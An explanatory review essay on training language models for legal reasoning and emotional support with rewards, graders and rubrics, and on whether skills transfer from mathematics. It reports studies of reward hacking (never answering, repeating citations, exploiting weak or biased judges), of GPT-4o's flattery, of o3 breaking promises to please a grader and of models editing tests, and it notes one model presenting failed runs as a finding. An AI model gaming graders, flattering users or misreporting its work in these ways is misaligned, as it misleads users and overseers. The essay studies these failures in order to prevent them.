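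One question concerned a contract clause. Before training, the model correctly replied "Answer: Yes". After training, it wrote 203 words about what happens when part of a contract is unenforceable and never answered the question.

The cause was probably a conflict between the length reward and the token limit. The prompt required the answer to come last, and the software cut off every response at 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. But the reward increased with length up to about 308 words, more than fit in 256 tokens. Responses grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to an average of 250 in the second half, leaving little or no room for the answer.

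The paper also offers a proof that never answering is optimal under this reward. The proof assumes that a response can contain as many citations, legal terms and words without a final answer as with one. Under that assumption, a policy that never answers earns at least as much as any policy with the same style. It earns more than a policy that sometimes answers briefly, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while the average attempt late in training scored about 1.0.

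"Optimal" is slightly misleading here, because a policy that wrote the same long essay and then answered would earn the same reward. The proof shows only that the policy has no incentive to answer, which is weaker than showing that it has an incentive not to. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of tokens. Testing the trained model with a higher token limit would help settle this. The researchers also trained only one model, and only once.

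They suggest adding a reward for correct answers, which they estimate would have to be worth more than about 2 points before a brief correct answer could compete with a long essay. This would work for questions with a clear answer, but in the case of the aunt's promise to her nephew, the grader would again reject a sound argument for the other side because it didn't match the answer key.

Another suggestion is to deduct at least 0.5 points for giving no answer. That would also penalise a model for waiting for a client to supply a missing fact, so it suits only questions that include all the necessary facts. Asking for the answer first and capping the reward for length below what the token limit allows are simpler changes that avoid this problem. Yu and colleagues, whose method checks definite values with a program, go further and give zero to any response that exceeds the maximum length.

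The researchers had also designed a score to detect responses that merely look lawyerly. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, for right and wrong answers alike. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the reward was already increasing, so it was useless as an independent check. Accuracy on 84 reserved questions was a much better warning sign. It fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, with more than 90% of training still to come.

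### Repeating a genuine citation

The third remedy in *Better Call Reward* is to count only citations that a program can find in a legal database, which would stop a policy from earning points for invented cases. But Hu and colleagues showed in an experiment that a policy can exploit even a lookup that works perfectly.

The reward for Chinese legal answers is the share of statute citations that are genuine. An answer that cites three statutes, one of them invented, gets a reward of 0.67. If it cites one of the genuine statutes nine more times, 11 of its 12 citations are genuine and the reward rises to 0.92, even though the answer still cites the invented statute.

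Hu and colleagues trained one model with this reward switched on throughout, alongside rewards for the legal tasks themselves. They trained another with LABPO, their method for scheduling rewards:

| | Before RL | Reward always on | LABPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation reward | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Score for applying statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
| Citations per response | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
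| Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

When the reward was always on, the model learned to repeat itself and hardly improved at law. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that repetition explains most of the increase in reward. Before RL, a typical response contained about 1.5 false citations. If a response had the same 1.5 false citations out of a total of 12.46, its reward would be 0.88.

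LABPO treats rewards such as this one as temporary aids:

1. It adds one extra reward to the main rewards, which measure performance on the legal tasks.
2. It regularly tests the policy on separate development questions.
3. If the best score on those questions has barely improved over several tests (four in the example the paper describes), it removes the extra reward.
4. It restores the policy to its best saved version and tries the next extra reward.

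This limits how long the policy can exploit a faulty reward, and the rollback undoes some of the damage. The method does not repair the reward, though, and the LABPO model still repeated statutes slightly more than before. It also needs a trustworthy score on the development questions. Hu and colleagues could take theirs from court documents, but a developer working on emotional support would have no comparable score.

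Counting each statute only once would block this trick, but a policy could then list many genuine statutes that have nothing to do with the case. *Better Call Reward* proposes rewarding the number of genuine citations, which would encourage this. A lookup works better for removing credit for false citations than for awarding points for genuine ones.

### Satisfying a rubric without improving the answer

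A good rubric rewards substance, so it should be harder to exploit than a count of citations. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this at Scale AI on medical and scientific questions. They trained the same small model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then evaluated the results with a panel of three leading models from different companies, none of which was used as a judge in training.

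Whenever the policy gained credit for a criterion it had failed at the previous check, the researchers asked whether all three panel members rejected that credit:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the panel before RL, medicine | Newly gained credit that the panel rejected, medicine | The same, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
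| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The weak judge scored respectably before training, but by the end the panel considered most of the new credit it gave undeserved. For comparison, the AI judge in LexRubric, a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, agreed with legal experts on about 79% of criteria. The two judges were compared with different reference graders, but a similar score does not guarantee that a judge will stay reliable during training.

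Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three kinds of mistake, each making up roughly a third:

| The judge's mistake | How it might look in law or emotional support |
|---|---|
| It gives full credit for part of a criterion | A memo must discuss the aunt's motive and the matching stipend, but mentions only her motive |
| It fills in something the response did not state | A reply must ask whether the friend is safe, but says only "Please look after yourself" |
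| It accepts a related point in place of the right one | A memo says that a Korean court rejected a claim when it actually dismissed the suit |

The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical, since the study covered neither legal reasoning nor emotional intelligence. But lawyers found the third kind of mistake in AI judges' grading of Korean cases, so there is reason to expect it in legal training. The study's strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, with nearly the same proportion of each kind. Splitting compound criteria would help with the first kind. The other two are misreadings, which better-written criteria can reduce but probably not eliminate.

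Even accurate grading did not ensure better answers. The panel compared answers to medical prompts from the untrained model and the model trained with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by about 1 point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

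This probably happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only about 9% for being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than to foresee every way it could go wrong. A consolation rubric with the same imbalance could train a model to answer two sentences about someone's mother by naming a feeling, validating it, asking a question and offering help, all in one reply.

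Making the most important criteria *required* offers no protection if the judge wrongly marks them as met or the rubric does not mention the fault.

It is also unclear how much worse the trained answers were. The strong-judge model improved on HealthBench until the end of training, but about three quarters of the weight in that test's rubrics also rewards including content, so it may miss the same flaws. The panel consisted entirely of AI models, which could have their own bias against long answers. Physicians could resolve this by reading both sets of answers without a rubric, and lawyers could do the same for a trained legal model.

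A developer without an unseen panel can detect the decline another way. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. If training is working, the probabilities with and without the rubric should move closer together. In all four runs, this measure tracked the panel's scores, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of them. The weak judge's scores never indicated that training should stop.

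### Planting a bias to see when the policy finds it

Ordinary AI judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced one bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following or health questions and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, or a fixed format.

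The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. In the instruction-following runs, it took about 116 steps to start exploiting the bonus for particular words and 478 to start exploiting the bonus for self-praise. Wang and colleagues found that the policy generally started exploiting a bias sooner when good responses already tended to have the feature it rewarded early in training. Ordinary training then reinforced that feature along with the good responses.

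This is a bad sign for emotional support, where kind phrases appear in both good and empty replies. If a judge gave slightly too much credit for "I'm here for you", a policy would quickly learn to exploit that bias.

Learning to exploit the grader could leave a model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, the one trained without a planted bias 47.4, and the one trained with a bonus for self-praise 36.1. But Arena-Hard, another AI-judged test, didn't show all of the damage. On that test, the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bias scored 8.5. A judge not used in training can't detect exploitation if it rewards the same things as the training judge, so a developer should choose judges from different model families and have people read some of the responses.

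### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

The bias can also come from people. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

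OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the user ratings probably added to the problem, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies. It did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

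Suppose the grieving friend writes that their sister missed the funeral and that they are about to send her a furious message. The reply "You have every right to be angry. Send it" might well get a thumbs-up, while a reply that asks what they hope the sister will say back might get no rating. The friend rates the reply before the sister responds, so training never takes account of any quarrel that follows. Simulated users can create the same pressure, as in the RLVER scenarios where the character wants to hear that they did nothing wrong.

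OpenAI's automated tests before the release had good results, but none of them measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect after training on users' approval. Like the score for lawyerly appearance, the trial shared the reward's weakness. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

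The company promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when its test scores are good. A flattery test will catch flattery next time, and fresh readers can help find faults that nobody has thought to test for, without reading much. If 5% of a model's replies have a noticeable fault, 60 randomly chosen replies will include at least one faulty reply 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The reader still has to recognise the fault, and someone has to be willing to act on the report.

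### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

Training a model to be kind may cause problems besides flattery. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) told a model to make chatbot replies warmer while preserving every fact. Models they then trained to imitate the rewritten replies became less accurate and more likely to agree with users' mistakes.

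Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that imitating any new set of conversations can make a model forget other things. They trained models on 15,870 conversations in three versions: with the original replies, with warm ones, and with a tone that varied by topic. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where higher scores are better:

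| Test | Before | Original replies | Warm replies | Varied tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Avoiding common false beliefs | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Honesty under pressure | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Trivia | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Empathy in counselling replies | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 | 3.36 |

The model got worse on every measure in the table even when it imitated the original replies, so warmth cannot be the only cause. The warm version did better than the original version on mathematics and honesty but worse on trivia. Two other models also lost accuracy on several tests without a change in tone.

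Shi and colleagues' second experiment gives more support to the concern about warmth than their title suggests. They made a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, which avoided most of the forgetting. In one version every reply was warm. In the other, replies were direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm where the user wanted agreement, and warm for emotional support. The prompts were the same, but the scores for honesty under pressure differed:

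| Model | Before | Warm everywhere | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Training the models to be warm in every reply made all three less honest. Matching the tone to the task improved honesty in each model, although two remained less honest than before training. Part of the benefit may come from the firm replies, which taught the models to disagree, rather than from the reduced warmth. Even with those replies, Llama resisted agreeing with the user in only 9.6% of the cases designed to test this, up from 3.7%.

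A developer can therefore probably teach warmth without much loss of accuracy by including situations where the kind reply has to contain unwelcome facts. In RL, that means grading both the facts and the tone of each reply. These experiments trained models to imitate examples, which limit how warm a model becomes, whereas an RL reward for warmth has no limit unless the developer builds one in.

### Models that learn to please the grader

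A policy can exploit a grader without knowing that one exists. But a capable model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is difficult to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that pursues the task itself.

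The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of an RL run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. None of the documents showed a model acting on the preferences.

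Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewards finishing, so that belief did not make it more dishonest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty, however, made it keep its promise. Its honesty had come to depend heavily on what it thought would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

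The late version might simply have been more responsive to anything it had read, so the researchers tested how models handled conflicts between different authorities over harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over the course of RL, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

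Learning to exploit one grader may make a model more responsive to whatever it believes a grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests, during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In one of them, gpt-oss-120b, changing the grader's supposed preference between two coding styles shifted behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before that training. In the other, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheating, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit tests.

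The evidence for growth during RL comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The method took a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. Nobody has shown that rewards for legal analysis or emotional support have the same effect, but the test would be easy to adapt. Researchers could give one copy of a legal model documents in which graders reward confident conclusions while clients want to hear about doubts, and give another copy documents that describe the reverse. For a support model, the documents could describe graders who reward agreement and users who want candour.

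If a model that can recognise tests learned to satisfy the grader instead of the task, good results from a judge not used in training would be less reassuring. Such a judge can reveal that the model has learned to exploit one judge's weaknesses, but a model that recognises the test can still behave well until the test ends. People would have to check its work where nothing suggests a test, for example by reviewing its answers to ordinary legal requests or, with users' permission, its ordinary conversations.

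## Will these skills improve without graders built for them?

Building a grader for law or emotional support takes a lot of expert work, and a model may still learn to exploit the grader. Developers could avoid this work if training on mathematics and code also made models better at advising clients and consoling people. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner reduces the dispute to two open questions: where else computers can grade answers to hard problems, and how much progress on those problems improves performance on other tasks.

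### Two predictions

The case for dedicated graders starts from Wei's observation that training works best where checking is easy. RL strengthens whatever the reward measures, so if nobody can measure good legal advice, nothing in training pushes the policy toward it. In *90% of human expertise is not verifiable*, Pareto, the data company behind AttuneBench, estimates that about 90% of expert work depends on subjective judgement. The figure is its own rough average across projects in law, healthcare, software and other fields. Even in mathematics and code, Pareto estimates that only about 20% of an expert's routine work has a definite check.

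Pareto adds that developers damage tasks by forcing them into a checkable form. For example, a developer could rewrite the question about the aunt's promise to ask only whether the nephew gave up a legal right. A program could grade the yes-or-no answer, but the model would no longer have to decide which facts matter or address the other side's argument.

Pareto has a commercial interest in this view, and the argument is missing a step. Even if no program can grade 90% of a lawyer's work, training on the other 10% might still improve a model's performance on the 90%.

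The opposing case is that RL on checkable problems teaches habits that are useful elsewhere. Toner points out that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have learned to notice a mistake and go back, and to break a problem into parts. Lawyers need both habits. Toner also quotes two optimistic predictions from 2025. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicted that reasoning models would pull ahead "in many domains we would not expect", including some without easy checks. In a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, models become good enough at judging subjective things, such as the quality of work, to help train better models.

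Lambert's claim is about whether skills transfer, and Kokotajlo's is about whether general models can judge. People often confuse both with a third idea, that large models have already absorbed professional standards from the judgments, textbooks and advice columns in their training text. The differences matter to a developer's budget. If skills transfer, the developer needs no reward for legal reasoning. If general models can judge, the developer still has to train on legal prompts but can skip the expert criteria. If the model has already absorbed the standards, a modest number of expert examples might be enough to get it to apply them.

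Toner guesses that automatic grading will spread to a small proportion of the tasks people care about, and that the resulting skills will carry over well enough that each other field will need only a small hand-made dataset. "Small" could still mean hundreds or thousands of examples. Toner is unsure whether one dataset could cover a task as broad as being a personal assistant or only one as narrow as booking a flight.

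### Do skills carry over from mathematics?

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) directly tested transfer to open-ended requests. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not yet trained as a chatbot, with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each. The copies differed only in their prompts and their reward. The reward was either a check against a known answer or a score from a general-purpose reward model. Two AI-judged tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, measured how often each copy's replies to ordinary requests beat another model's. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems.

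| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | – | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many fields | Answer check | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

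Training on mathematics alone also improved conversation, producing 45% of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard. General-Reasoner-4B, a model of the same size that learned from 46 times as many checkable questions, still fell short of chat training, scoring 30.3 and 65.0 on the same benchmarks. Changing the reward but not the prompts did little for the model copies trained on mathematics. The largest gains required both open-ended prompts and a grader that could compare whole replies.

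This is evidence against relying on checkable tasks alone, but it doesn't support building dedicated graders, because the reward model that made the difference was a general one. The experiment may also overstate how much training on mathematics would help a commercial model, because a base model can gain a lot just by learning to answer the question clearly, which commercial models already do. AI judges scored the conversations and may share some of the reward model's preferences, although chat training still led on Arena-Hard (77.0 to 62.8) after a correction for length and formatting.

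Other studies suggest that transfer depends on what the model already knows. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science improved after RL in other fields, while logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when models were trained on them directly. The paper's explanation is that models know the first group of subjects deeply from pretraining, so RL in almost any field draws that knowledge out. The hardest tasks gained little or nothing from RL in other fields. *When Domains Interact* (2026) also found that logic and puzzles hardly improved after RL on other subjects.

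Training on one skill can also make a model worse at another. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), the largest models, with 14 billion parameters, got worse at a logic puzzle as their mathematics training went on. Transfer also depends on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics with RL carried their gains to other tasks much better than models trained by imitation, which often lost abilities they already had. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) still described the extent of transfer as actively debated.

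None of these studies tested legal analysis or emotional support. Law could resemble mathematics, because models have trained on enormous numbers of judgments and textbooks, or it could resemble the puzzles, because each dispute combines facts in a new way.

The most relevant evidence from law suggests that training one skill may not improve others. Extra training in reasoning made models worse at declining to answer, and in *LexReward*, rewarding checkable answers did not improve the legal basis for those answers. Harvey's training on legal documents barely helped with PRBench's hard questions, so skills may not transfer far even within law.

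In the cleanest legal comparison, Lee and colleagues trained one policy on Korean court cases with a reward for each legal issue and another with a reward for the final order alone. The reward for each issue worked better, even for predicting the order, the part of the task that had a simple check. Both rewards used an AI judge, and both policies received the same penalty for degenerate text such as repeated phrases.

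PERM offers a rough comparison for emotional support. Its reward built for empathy raised the EQ-Bench 3 score about three times as much as a general-purpose reward model did. An AI judge graded that test, so it is uncertain whether people would notice a difference of the same size.

### Can general models do the judging?

For law, general models are the best graders currently available. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a human-verified test of how well models pick the better of competing legal answers, found that strong general models were more robust than existing reward models, whose skills transferred less reliably to legal tasks. The paper recommends giving general models extra legal knowledge and more reasoning instead of training a specialist. However, its tasks mostly concern Chinese law, and the best available grader may still not be good enough to train against. GPT-4o mini, for example,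 graded medical answers respectably until a policy learned to exploit it.

Grading is easier when an expert has already answered the question. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that different models gave very consistent right-or-wrong verdicts across many fields when they had an expert-written reference answer. They also trained a grader with only 7 billion parameters to give these verdicts, without much labelling in each field. But models that agree may share a mistake. The method also still needs experts to write answers, even if they no longer grade them, and this suits tax disputes much better than messages of condolence.

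General AI judges do worse where taste matters. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a study in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. Letting the judges look up sources, or telling them to judge as a scientist would, hardly helped. A 14-billion-parameter reward model trained on the scientists' ratings beat leading models by up to 27% and was nearly as consistent as human peer reviewers.

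That seems to contradict *LegalRewardBench*, but the training data may explain the difference. Evans's reward model was trained on thousands of expert verdicts on the same kind of work it had to judge. Most reward models on the market were not trained on a comparable set of lawyers' verdicts. If that explains the difference, training a specialist judge is worthwhile only for developers who can afford such verdicts.

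Emotional support looks more like the scientists' ratings than like a tax question with a reference answer. On AttuneBench, five of eleven general models matched participants' rankings of replies no better than chance. Waiting for better models may not be enough, since newer judges did not consistently beat older ones in He and colleagues' study of software engineering.

### Is the standard already in the model?

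The contracts professors' preference for AI answers suggests that general training can teach models much of the standard for a short tutoring answer. But models may not be able to apply everything they know. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, models wrote better medical rubrics when they could see a reference answer, which suggests that they could not recall the whole standard without one.

Evans's result supports the same conclusion. If the judges had already learned the scientists' standard, an instruction to judge like a scientist should have brought out more of it. Training on ratings did what the instruction could not, but the result doesn't show whether training taught the judges the standard or brought out one they had already learned.

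This idea has much less to offer for emotional support. A model may well have read the published guides to consoling the bereaved, but they don't contain what a particular friend wants to hear about their mother. Most models tested on AttuneBench did not improve even when they received the participant's mood and questionnaire results. The skill to develop is finding out what the person wants during the conversation, and a reader of finished replies can easily miss whether a model has it.

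### What released models can show

Commercial models are getting better at work that is hard to check. In the Remote Labor Index, models attempt real freelance projects, from architecture to video, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% when the index appeared to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. But the newer models also had better supporting software, and their developers may have trained them on similar projects with graders built for the purpose. Toner had the same trouble interpreting the quality of Deep Research, OpenAI's web research tool. It could mean that reasoning skills transfer, or that OpenAI had found a way to grade browsing tasks on a large scale.

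Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own employees' work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphics, short research reports and research plans (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee, and made one attempt without human help.

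In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. They call this a failed task because a person would still have to find and fix every mistake. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to answer that 22% of runs returned nothing, and then presented those failures as a key finding. Epoch has already removed a basic chart-making task, though, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time.

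*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found again in the November round that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmarks. A top benchmark score evidently doesn't guarantee acceptable work. But the result doesn't show that work involving judgement needs its own graders, because nobody outside the companies knows what they trained their models on.

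Epoch's tasks do not include legal advice or emotional support. They are more like writing a legal memo than giving emotional support, because an employer can write down what a finished report must contain.

### What expert criteria cost

According to Pareto, an expert may spend 30 to 40 hours on one training task, and the whole process can take four weeks. In one of its data-science projects, about 70% of the tasks needed changes to reach the right difficulty. The right difficulty often means that a model succeeds in one to seven of ten attempts, which gives GRPO the variation in rewards it needs. A task that is right for today's model will be too easy for a better one, so some of this work must be repeated for each new model.

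Simpler legal tasks cost far less. LexRubric's $154,000 for 872 questions comes to about $177 each. Harvey's large run used about 1,750 tasks, and the estimates for a set of that size differ enormously:

| Basis | Cost per task | Cost of 1,750 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LexRubric's average | $177 | about $310,000 |
| 35 hours of expert time, at an assumed $100 an hour | $3,500 | about $6.1 million |

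The second row amounts to about 30 years of full-time work. A large AI company can afford either sum, but a legal charity or a counselling service could afford neither. Toner notes that expert grading also takes time, which is hard to buy.

Language models can write grading criteria at almost no cost, and Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written by physicians trained a model no better than machine-written ones based on a reference answer. Money is therefore better spent on the reference answers. In law, courts and law schools already produce material for these, in the form of judgments and marking schemes. For emotional support, a developer would have to pay people to have conversations and say what they wanted from each conversation, as Pareto did. Toner suggests that users could mark whether an AI agent had succeeded, which is cheap, but OpenAI's flattering update shows the risk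 of relying on people's immediate ratings of replies.

Pareto, Scale AI and Surge AI all sell expert data or evaluations, so they benefit if developers believe that every field needs its own. AI companies are tempted to believe the opposite, because they would much rather add computing power than recruit lawyers. Pareto's essay also includes a reason not to buy too much. The company predicts that methods for grading one kind of work will combine to make it possible to grade related kinds. If so, a good grader for contract disputes would reduce the need for one for tenancy disputes.

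### An experiment to separate the views

Researchers could settle much of this by extending Yin and colleagues' design to law and emotional support. They would start with one open model, already able to hold a conversation, and train copies of it with the same algorithm and the same amount of computing:

| Copy | Prompts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | None |
| Checkable | Mathematics and code | Answer check |
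| General judge | Legal problems or requests for support | A strong AI judge without special criteria |
| Dedicated | The same as for the general judge | Criteria from lawyers, or from people who have received support |

If skills transfer, the copy trained on checkable tasks should clearly beat the untrained one. The copy trained with dedicated criteria should have no advantage over the one graded by a general model if general models can judge these skills. To test whether the model has already learned the standard, the researchers could train more copies with criteria based on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 expert examples. If 100 examples worked as well as 10,000, the model had probably already learned it. The optimists predict that dedicated criteria will become less valuable as models improve, and repeating the whole experiment with larger models would test that.

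People would have to do the final grading, without seeing the rubrics. Lawyers could compare memos on legal problems that leave out a fact. For emotional support, people with a real problem could each talk to one copy of the model and report how they were doing that day and a few weeks later.

The legal half would take relatively little expert time. If lawyers really preferred one copy's memos 55% of the time, about 780 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. At an hour each, the comparisons would take as much expert time as Pareto says goes into about 22 training tasks.
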